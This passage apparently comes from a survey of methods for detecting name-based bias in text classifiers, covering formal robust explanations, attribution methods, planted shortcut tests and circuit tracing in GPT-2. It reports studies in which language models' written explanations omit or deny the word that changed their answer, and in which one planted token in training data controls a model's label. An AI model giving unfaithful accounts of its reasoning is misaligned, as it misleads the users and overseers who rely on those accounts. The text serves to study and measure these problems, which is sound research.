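The result also depends on the size of the perturbation set. The box for a larger *k* always contains the box for a smaller one, so a decision that is biased at *k* = 27 is also biased at every higher value. With a large enough *k*, the test would find many decisions biased even if names had little influence on them. A box around the 375 nearest neighbours of "Hayek" may well contain words that are not names, and could even include words of criticism. If the label changes only when such a word replaces "Hayek", the classifier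 may be working correctly. The smallest *k* at which a decision becomes biased would be more informative than whether it is biased at one chosen *k*.

A proof that a decision is biased may also depend on a vector that no text could produce, since the vectors that reverse the label may not belong to any word. A ball of radius 0.05 around "Derrida", for example, might not contain any other word. A proof that a decision is unbiased still holds for every real word in the region, because it covers every point.

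An analyst can close this gap by finding an actual name that reverses the label. For "Derrida", this would take one pass through the vocabulary. If "Austin", "Powers" and "Goldmember" are the protected words, 27 candidates for each give 19,683 sentences, which a small network can label quickly. Trying 375 candidates for each of the five name words in the Hayek sentence would produce more than seven trillion combinations, most of which would not be plausible names. Replacing the two people's full names with names from a list of 1,000 would require only a million sentences, all of which someone could write.

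Complete enumeration is practical in other settings with a limited number of inputs. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a set of rules that allows or blocks the actions of an AI agent. The rules use ten features and have 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate every minimal sufficient set for each input without a verifier. They found more than one set for 52% of the inputs. At least for these rules, a tool that returned a single set would often not show whether the decision depended on a given feature.

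La Malfa and colleagues don't report how many of their 120 texts received a biased decision. Their sample also couldn't give a reliable rate for ordinary reviews, because they deliberately included extreme texts and texts that classifiers tend to get wrong.

### Why a reliable-looking explanation may guarantee nothing

Anchors is a widely used method that searches for sufficient words by sampling. It keeps a set of words fixed and varies the rest of the text at random, using a language model to suggest replacements. A set that almost always preserves the label is called an anchor. An anchor's precision is the probability that the label stays the same when its words are kept. Its coverage is the probability that a random variation of the text contains those words.

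Every robust explanation has a precision of 1 as long as the random replacements stay within the perturbation sets. The reverse does not hold. La Malfa and colleagues checked how many anchors were also robust explanations, using boxes with *k* = 15 for the fully connected networks and *k* = 25 for the convolutional ones:

| Network | Dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Share that were robust |
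|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows with an example how precision can be so high without any guarantee. A classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first is worth 1,000 points and each of the others is worth one, and the classifier says "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with all 1,000 features, keeping only the first preserves the answer with a probability of more than 0.999999, because random values for the other 999 add about 500 points on average and only 250 are needed. A huge number of inputs with the first feature still reverse the decision, but random sampling would almost never find one. Guaranteeing the answer requires keeping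 the first feature and 250 others.

An anchor without names therefore does not prove that a decision is unbiased. One particular name that reverses the label may hardly affect an average over many random changes to the whole text.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Anchors, because the boxes contain points that are not words and Anchors tests only real words. Some of the failures may correspond to no possible text. On the other hand, the boxes cover a much smaller range of changes than Anchors samples from, which should have made it easier for an anchor to pass. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was never meant to provide this kind of guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) similarly found that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and from the method of Carter and colleagues were truly sufficient.

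The search for robust explanations can also repair an anchor. La Malfa and colleagues require the explanation to include all the anchor's words, then find the fewest extra words that make it robust. If the extra words must include a name, the anchor left out a word needed for its guarantee.

### Larger networks

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) argue that exact solvers such as Marabou cannot handle large networks, partly because they do not run on graphics processors. Their method starts with a faster, approximate verifier, which calculates limits that always contain the network's true range of outputs but are usually wider than necessary. The proof is valid if the label stays the same across this wider range. A label that changes somewhere in the wider range may still stay the same for every output the network can actually produce.

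FAME tests many pixels of an image together and finds a large group that can vary without changing the label. It tests them together because two changes can be harmless individually but reverse a decision when combined. FAME adds up the most that each pixel could contribute to a reversal, and lets pixels vary only while the total is too small to cause one. On a network for traffic signs, its explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds. Those from an earlier method, VeriX+, contained 338 features and took 185 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

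Robust explanations take much longer to compute for some networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested an image network with about 230,000 ReLU units, each of which can complicate the proof. Standard robust explanations took about seven hours per image on one dataset, even with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The verifier found no counterexamples in these runs, so the explanations consisted entirely of pixels on which it had run out of time.

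If a search treats every unfinished query as a failure, a name can end up in the explanation just because the verifier was too slow, which would be a serious problem in a test for bias. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate features where the verifier found a change that reverses the label from features where it reached no answer. Their version took just under two hours per image on the same dataset. On average, it found such a change for 467 pixels and reached no answer for 266. A test for decision bias should likewise report "biased", "unbiased" or "unknown".

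The most direct progress on text concerns transformers, which are networks such as BERT. They are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the limits on these products. If two numbers *q* and *k* each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and also at most *k*. An earlier method always used the same one of these limits. Liu and colleagues instead choose the better one or search for the best weighted average of the two.

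Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers for SST and Yelp reviews with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact model with four. In each test, they let one word vary within an ε-ball and looked for the largest ε at which the label provably stayed the same. When that word is a name, this is the single query that determines whether a decision is biased. On SST, the search for the best average took about 16 minutes per test for the six-layer model and under five minutes for TinyBERT, compared with 11 and 4 seconds for the earlier method. However, it let them verify an ε up to 3.6 times as large for the six-layer models.

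The experiments did not single out names, and a full name usually has at least two words. A proof may also fail because the limits are approximate, even when the decision is not biased. Proving that a decision is biased requires an actual change that reverses the label.

Researchers can also try to prove properties of part of a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) examines circuits, small parts of a network that perform a particular task, including whether a circuit's decision stays the same when irrelevant parts of the input change. This is closely related to decision bias, but a proof about a circuit does not cover a name's influence through the rest of the network.

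Another approach trains the classifier to produce its own explanations, without proving them correct. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, gave BERT a second output that marks a sufficient set of words. During training, the model receives each text twice, the second time with only the marked words intact. Training penalises the model if the label changes or if it marks too many words.

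On IMDB, one version of the model marked 29% of the text on average. When the researchers replaced all the other words with BERT's blank token, the label stayed the same for 98% of the reviews. Another version, trained to handle random replacements, marked about half the text, and the label stayed the same for 96% of the reviews. Both versions lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. They produced an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, while Anchors took 22 seconds and failed to finish within ten minutes for a fifth of the reviews.

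For decision bias, these explanations are much weaker evidence than a proof. A marked set without names may still fail for a name that the test did not try. A marked set may also include a name unnecessarily, because the training does not look for alternatives that exclude protected words. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot test a classifier already in use.

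## How reliably highlighting methods find the deciding word

Attribution scores take much less computation than robust explanations and work on models of any size. But the highest-scoring word is not guaranteed to be the one that decides the label, so researchers have to test how often it is.

### How four methods score a word

Bastings and colleagues compared four kinds of method, three of which use gradients. A gradient measures how fast a label's score changes when the numbers in a word's vector change slightly. If *x*ᵢ is the vector of word *i* and *s*(*y*, *x*) is the score of label *y*, the gradient is

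*g*ᵢ = ∂*s*(*y*, *x*) / ∂*x*ᵢ

The gradient has one entry for each number in the word's vector, so a highlighting method needs a rule for combining the entries into a single score. Two common choices are the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and the mean of the entries. The gradient (3, −4) has a length of 5 but a mean of −0.5, because the positive and negative entries nearly cancel. The length is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the label's score is to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the label.

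Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and adds the products:

score of word *i* = *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ

If "Spielberg" has the vector (0.3, 0.1) and the gradient (3, −4), its score is 3 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. A positive score means the word supports the label.

Both methods look at the network only at the original text, which can mislead if the output has levelled off. Suppose a label's score rises in step with a single input number until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although lowering the input to 0 would remove the label's whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradients at *m* points along a straight path from a neutral baseline *b* to the text:

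score of word *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σ *g*ᵢ(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient, 0.5, multiplied by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the full effect of the input. For text, the baseline can be zeros or the vectors for a blank token.

LIME does not use gradients. Like Anchors, it makes many random variations of the text, but it then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs:

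*s*(*y*, *z*) ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if a variation keeps word *i* and 0 if it hides or deletes the word. Variations closer to the original text count more in the fit. The weight *w*ᵢ is the word's score.

### Why a score does not settle whether a decision is biased

Even an accurate score does not show whether a word decided the label. For example, a classifier might add 1.5 for "great" and 1.1 for a certain actor's name, subtract 1.8 for "boring", and label a review positive if the total is above zero. For this model, gradient times input, integrated gradients with an empty review as the baseline, and LIME all return exactly these weights.

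| Words in the review | Total | Total without the name | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, name, boring | +0.8 | −0.3 | yes |
| great, name | +2.6 | +1.5 | no |

In the review with all three words, "great" scores highest, but removing the name alone makes the label negative. In the shorter review, the name has the same score of 1.1, yet the label stays positive without it. The length of the gradient ignores signs, so it would rank "boring" first in the longer review, even though removing "boring" would strengthen the positive label.

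In a linear model, an analyst could compare the name's score with the total to see whether removing the name would reverse the label. Removing it from the longer review reverses the positive label because the name's score of 1.1 is greater than the total of 0.8. In a neural network, the effect of removing a name depends on the words around it, so the same comparison is only a guess. An analyst also can't predict the effect of replacing the name from the original review's scores, because they contain no information about the new name. For example, a second actor's name with a weight of −0.5 would lower the total by 1.6 instead of 1.1.

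### Tests with planted shortcuts

In the "eastwood" example, the length of the gradient ranked the name highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. The sentence alone doesn't show which method was right.

Bastings and colleagues therefore ran the methods on models with three kinds of planted shortcut:

- Single token: one artificial token marks a text as positive and another marks it as negative.
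- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label only if a third artificial token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two kinds that need a pair of tokens, the researchers also added one of the tokens alone to some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the models had to learn the combination. Names are often more like these pairs than like single tokens, since "Clint" or "Eastwood" alone may not have the effect of the full name.

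The accuracy check described earlier showed that the models relied on these tokens, so a highlight that missed them was wrong.

The researchers then measured precision at *k*, the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. They also measured the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all of the shortcut's tokens. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other 40th, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 40. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

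The table gives the precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. Besides SST and IMDB, the tests included Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Integrated gradients started from a blank token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 variations of each text.

| Model and method | SST | IMDB | Toxic comments |
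|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
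| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient mean | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.48 / 0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

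No method was best for both models. The length of the gradient was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A method's success on single tokens also did little to predict its success on pairs. On IMDB, the precision of gradient times input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token's effect depended on context, and its mean rank went from 1 to 212.

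The mean rank also shows when a method highlights only part of a shortcut. With LIME on BERT, the precision for the token in context on IMDB was 0.77, but the mean rank was 97. A developer who looked at the top few words would often have seen one part of the shortcut and missed the other.

Small details of a method made a large difference to its precision. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length cut the precision for BERT by more than half. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team that used the mean had found only 12% to 13% of the single-token shortcuts in SST. For integrated gradients on BERT, the precision for single tokens in SST was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with the blank token. Increasing the steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. LIME's precision for single tokens in toxic comments rose from 0.67 with 100 variations to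 0.98 with 1,000.

The results favour the method that ranked "eastwood" highest, which makes it more likely that the BERT model was sensitive to the name. But the planted tokens determined the label completely, whereas the other words in a real review usually affect the prediction too. The length of the gradient also does not show which way the name pushed the prediction. Replacing "eastwood" and running the model again would be a more direct test.

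Bastings and colleagues based each result on a single trained model and tested only BERT and the LSTM. For GPT-style models, Eshuijs and colleagues developed Head-based Token Attribution, which the next section explains.

### Unknown shortcuts and false alarms

In the test with planted shortcuts, the researchers knew which shortcut each text contained. Someone checking a real classifier may not know which names to suspect, or whether the classifier uses a shortcut at all. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their main experiments use images, so the highlights mark pixels instead of words.

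They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. For some networks, every training image in one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on such a shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. For the normal networks, the share had to be below 10%.

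The researchers compared highlights with a standard measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 high similarity. They asked how closely the highlights of images with the hospital tag resembled an ideal highlight that marks only the tag:

| Task and method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
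|---|---|---|
| Bone age, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog images, the methods marked the tag about as strongly in a network that ignored it as in one that relied on it, so a user could not tell from the highlighting whether a network relied on the tag. If the same holds for text, a highlighted name is weak evidence that a classifier relies on it, unless the same method leaves the name unmarked in a classifier known to ignore it.

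A user who does not know about the tag may also look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the highlights on such images between normal networks and networks with the shortcut, and concluded that the highlights would not alert anyone to the problem. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb. The highlights did differ, though the similarity score does not measure whether a person could have learned anything from the difference.

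The researchers therefore ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without any explanation and 3 with highlights, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Highlights thus made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, a method that tests a model for a concept the user names.

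Adebayo and colleagues advise using highlights to check a specific suspicion. To do this, the user chooses inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and computes the scores for the label it favours. For example, to check whether a film review classifier relies on a particular actor's name, the user would collect reviews that mention the actor, since most randomly chosen reviews will not.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that highlights can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which predicts from a highlight whether the network that produced it had a shortcut. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without. The second classifier learned from 70 networks of each type and was tested on highlights from the other 30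 of each, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

With highlights from integrated gradients, accuracy was 72% to 83% on simple images of flat shapes, depending on the shortcut, and at least 98% on images of three-dimensional shapes. For the three-dimensional shapes, it stayed at least 98% even on images that did not contain the shortcut and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People looking at the same highlights would have seen no obvious sign of a problem.

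Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity measure can be hard to interpret. It gave values between 0.96 and 1 even for highlights they had generated as pure noise. Their own method gave 51%, which correctly indicates that the noise contained no information.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because one concerns what people notice and the other what a trained classifier can extract. That classifier also learned from 70 networks with the shortcut it was looking for, which an ordinary user would not have. An analyst with one sentiment classifier and no particular shortcut in mind would have to guess what to plant before training such a detector.

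### Built-in preferences and unstable highlights

A name can also score high because of the method itself. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested for this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by giving models a task with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, ten times each and recorded which token scored highest in each text. A method with no preference should give every position the top score equally often.

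All six methods departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain. The plain gradient usually had the strongest preference for certain positions. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients was more balanced across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The size of the preference depended on the method, the model and the data. ModernBERT was not consistently better than BERT.

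The preferences were weaker in a task with real signals. Kamp and colleagues trained the models to recognise causal statements, which contain expressions such as "because" or "as a result of". Each text had three sentences, which the researchers arranged in all six possible orders. For BERT, the top score fell somewhat too often on the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. In those texts the methods also marked more punctuation and function words, since there was no causal expression to mark.

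The plain gradient thus did badly here, although its length had worked best for BERT in the test with planted shortcuts. It may highlight the right token when that token fully determines the label, but otherwise produce scores that depend on position. Many names in reviews probably only partly determine the label. If a name at the start of a review scores high, moving its sentence elsewhere would show whether position contributed to the score.

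Retraining a classifier can also change its highlights. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. The two models in a pair gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For those texts, the researchers took the highest-scoring 25% of tokens from each model and measured the overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 12 tokens that share eight have an overlap of 8/16, or 50%.

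They also compared each trained model with a version that had not learned the task because its final layers had random values. The table shows the average overlap across four datasets and four types of model. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
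| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The incomplete overlap between trained models does not prove that the highlights are wrong. A review often contains several words of praise, and two models may reach the same label by relying on different ones. One model could even make a biased decision where the other does not. The comparison with the untrained model is more worrying, because training on the task hardly changed which tokens the gradient methods ranked highest. Much of the highlight may therefore reflect the text and the pretrained part of the model. SHAP did much better on this test.

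Zafar and colleagues also hid tokens one by one, starting with the highest score, until the label changed. For BERT on IMDB, this took 10% of the tokens with SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients, 46% with gradient length and 58% in random order. This ranking is almost the reverse of what one would expect from the planted shortcuts, where gradient length was the best method for BERT. Part of the reason may be that gradient length has no sign, so it can give "boring" a high score in a review labelled positive, even though hiding that word does nothing to reverse the label. This cannot be the whole reason, because multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign but made the results much worse in most cases. Hiding tokens also produces unnatural text, which may affect the methods differently.

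### Whether language models name the deciding word

A language model that classifies reviews can also explain its label in words. Such an explanation may be easier to understand than a highlight, but the model generates that explanation too, and may leave out the word that changed its answer.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models by inserting a random adjective or adverb into a question and running the model again. If the answer changed, they checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. The tasks involved common sense and the relation between two sentences, not sentiment.

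In one example, a model with 72 billion parameters read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and had to judge whether it implies that the man is outdoors. The model first gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. Changing "building" to "greyish building" made it give 93.8% to "yes". Its explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground, not the word "greyish". In another case, the word "exultantly" changed the model's answer and appeared in its explanation.

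Siegel and colleagues measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Counting only how often explanations mention the deciding word would give a perfect score to a model that repeats the whole question. Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 8 of those 10 but also 18 of the other 90. The explanations mention 80% of the deciding words, but the correlation is only about 0.41 because 18 of the 26 words they mention made no difference.

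This correlation depends heavily on how rare the deciding words are. In one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the 72-billion-parameter model's answer. The researchers therefore added a measure that does not depend on this share and accounts for both short and long explanations. By every measure, models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations, and larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family.

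The test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so it does not cover names. It inserts them one at a time, so it misses cases in which either of two words would be enough to produce the answer. It also searches only for the word itself, so the word counts as mentioned even if it is described as irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues warn that results on ordinary tasks may overestimate faithfulness where people would disapprove of the real reason. On a common-sense question, the reason that sounds best is often the real one. When a biased classifier labels a film review positive because of an actor's name, the real reason is different from the one that sounds best, since no one would accept the name as a reason for the label.

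In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) examined seven language models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding on job applications, loans or university admissions. Their automated method proposes features that might matter, tests whether each has a statistically significant effect on the decisions, and checks whether the models cite it as a reason. They found unacknowledged effects of gender, race, religion and ethnicity, and of less expected features such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing. These are patterns over many cases, so they do not show which individual decisions were biased.

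Asking a model more directly does not necessarily help. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 8 billion parameters whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The replies barely matched the truth, with correlations of −0.01 for Llama 3.1 and 0.11 for Qwen 3. Training the models on examples with the correct reply raised the correlations to 0.54 and 0.55. But when the same models had to explain their answers freely, they often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

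The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned an inserted word if and only if it had changed the answer. This raised the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Some of the gain may not come from better disclosure, because the rewards were based on the models' decisions before training, and those decisions may have changed since.

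The effect of the training carried over to other datasets but only weakly to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.18 when the influence was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no comparable effect. A model trained to report inserted adverbs may therefore still not report that an actor's name changed its label. Both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

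Explanations do better as a general guide to a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether other models predict a model's answers more accurately after reading its explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So an explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well and still omit the word that decided a particular case. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend, so a more powerful classifier does not necessarily explain itself better.

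Users can also ask a model to list the important words instead of giving a reason. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) asks for the three most important words in a customer review, then shows the model a slightly edited review with a different label and lets it revise the list. The limit stops the model from listing every word, but the model can still list three emotive words and omit a name that decided the label.

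The features a model gives as its explanation can also depend on how it is asked. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model rates as important with those it changes when it has to reverse its own answer. The two sets overlapped little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 and more for Claude 4.6. Both sets can be correct, because a feature can matter in general without being part of the smallest change that reverses an answer. But a user who asked for only one set could easily mistake it for a complete list.

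Training a model to identify the deciding word requires knowing that word in advance. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) gets this word from an attribution method and trains models on one-word explanations for tasks that include classifying the sentiment of tweets. The models can then learn the method's mistakes. For example, if the method misses names, the models will learn to miss them too.

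Asking a model to explain its prediction can change the label it gives. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests affect accuracy. An analyst should therefore check that the model gives the same label with and without the request, because otherwise the explanation is for a different decision from the one being studied.

It is more useful to ask the model for an edit that the analyst can test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model classifies a paragraph, then rewrites it with as few changes as possible so that the label should flip. It then classifies the new version separately. If the edit replaces only an actor's name and the label does flip, the decision was biased, whatever reasons the model gives. But models may rarely choose such an edit. In one example from the paper, the rewritten review calls the film "engaging,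 enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Changing emotive words like these does not show whether a different name would also have flipped the label.

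## How an actor's name comes to decide a prediction inside a language model

Highlights and written explanations can point to a name without showing how it changes the label. To find out how, Eshuijs and colleagues added actors' names to GPT-2's training data and traced the names' influence through the network.

### Two planted actors

Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB reviews in which one actor's name goes with positive reviews and another's with negative reviews. The paper calls them the "good" and the "bad" actor. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these reviews with the "A" or "B" prompt described earlier. They then tested it on reviews with the original actor's name, the good actor's name and the bad actor's name:

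| Actor in the review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.09% | 69.91% |
| Good | 96.78% | 33.43% |
| Bad | 54.30% | 87.41% |

A planted name raises accuracy when it agrees with the review and lowers it when it doesn't. Averaging the two would hide much of the damage. With the good actor in every review, for example, accuracy over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews is 65%, only 12 points below the 77% with the original actors. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), which counts only the cases where the name contradicts the review. If Acc₊ and Acc₋ stand for the accuracy on positive and negative reviews, the size of the change is

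ACAC = ½ [(Acc₊(original) − Acc₊(bad)) + (Acc₋(original) − Acc₋(good))]

The bad actor lowers performance on positive reviews by 29.79 points (84.09 − 54.30), and the good actor lowers performance on negative reviews by 36.48 points (69.91 − 33.43). The average drop is about 33 points.

The table also gives a lower limit on how many decisions are biased. When the bad actor replaces the good one, the share of positive reviews that the model labels correctly falls from 96.78% to 54.30%, so the label must change for at least 42% of them. By the same reasoning, it changes for at least 54% of the negative reviews. If actors' names are protected, all these decisions are biased. Proving this requires no verifier, because both versions of each review are ordinary text.

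The rest of the review still affects the prediction. With the good actor's name, the model labels 97% of the positive reviews as positive, but only 67% of the negative ones.

### How often a name has to occur

Eshuijs and colleagues varied how many training reviews contained a planted name. A name in 0.1% of the reviews (about 25) already affected the predictions. At 1% (about 250), the name decided the label almost by itself. The paper once gives 72 out of 24,862 reviews as 0.03%, which would be only about seven reviews. The correct figure is 0.3%.

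They also varied the purity of the correlation, which is the share of a name's reviews that have the label it is supposed to predict. A name that occurs in 90 positive and 10 negative reviews has a purity of 90%. Lower purity weakens the shortcut because the name is less useful for predicting the label. Few real actors appear only in films that every reviewer likes, so a real name may have to occur more often than a planted one to have the same effect.

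An earlier paper, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), varied the strength of shortcuts in a similar way. It distinguishes seven types of shortcut. Three depend on which words occur: a single term, any of several synonyms, or any word from a category such as countries. Two depend on style, either how formal the text is or which author it imitates. Of the other two, one depends on which subjects a text discusses, and one on its opinion of a subject other than the one being rated. The paper illustrates a single-term shortcut with "Spielberg" in positive film reviews, but its experiments used "honestly".

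The researchers added "honestly" to Yelp reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. They multiplied these probabilities by a strength λ between 0 and 1, and reversed them in a second test set. At full strength, BERT's accuracy was 63% on the normal test set and 36% on the reversed one. With 15 synonyms instead of one term, accuracy fell less, from 64% to 45%. A lower λ usually narrowed the gap between the two test sets.

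Larger models sometimes did worse on the reversed test set. For the word "honestly", Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.51 on the normal test set and 0.47 on the reversed one, while the version with 13 billion parameters fell from 0.72 to 0.16. Scores range from 0 to 1 and weight all star ratings equally.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, found that adding one token per text can be enough to control a model. They used LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices. In one experiment, every training text of one class contained a date. The researchers then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, and the model put 24,686 of them in that class. A model trained without the dates put 14,003 there.

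In most of their other experiments, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when the texts contained added tokens that agreed with the label. When dates made up 10% of the text in half the reviews of one class, accuracy rose by 12 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, but by less than one point for Llama 3 with 8 billion under similar conditions. Llama may still have used the tokens, since a model that already labels 97% of the texts correctly can gain at most three points. ACAC avoids this problem by testing names that contradict the review.

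### Following a name through GPT-2

The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part has 12 heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to these weights. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

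Every head and MLP adds its output to a running vector for the token. At the end, the model calculates the scores of "A" and "B" from the running vector of the prompt's last token. Their difference is called the logit difference:

*D* = *s*(B) − *s*(A)

A positive *D* means the review gets a positive label. Since every component adds to the same vector, researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to *D*.

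A head's attention weights are not enough to identify the heads responsible. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that attention can change dramatically without affecting the prediction. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore used path patching, which changes one connection in the network and measures the effect:

1. Run the model on the review with the original name and save the output of each component.
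2. Run it again with a planted name in place of the original.
3. Repeat one of the runs, but replace what one component passes to a particular later component with the value from the other run.
4. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

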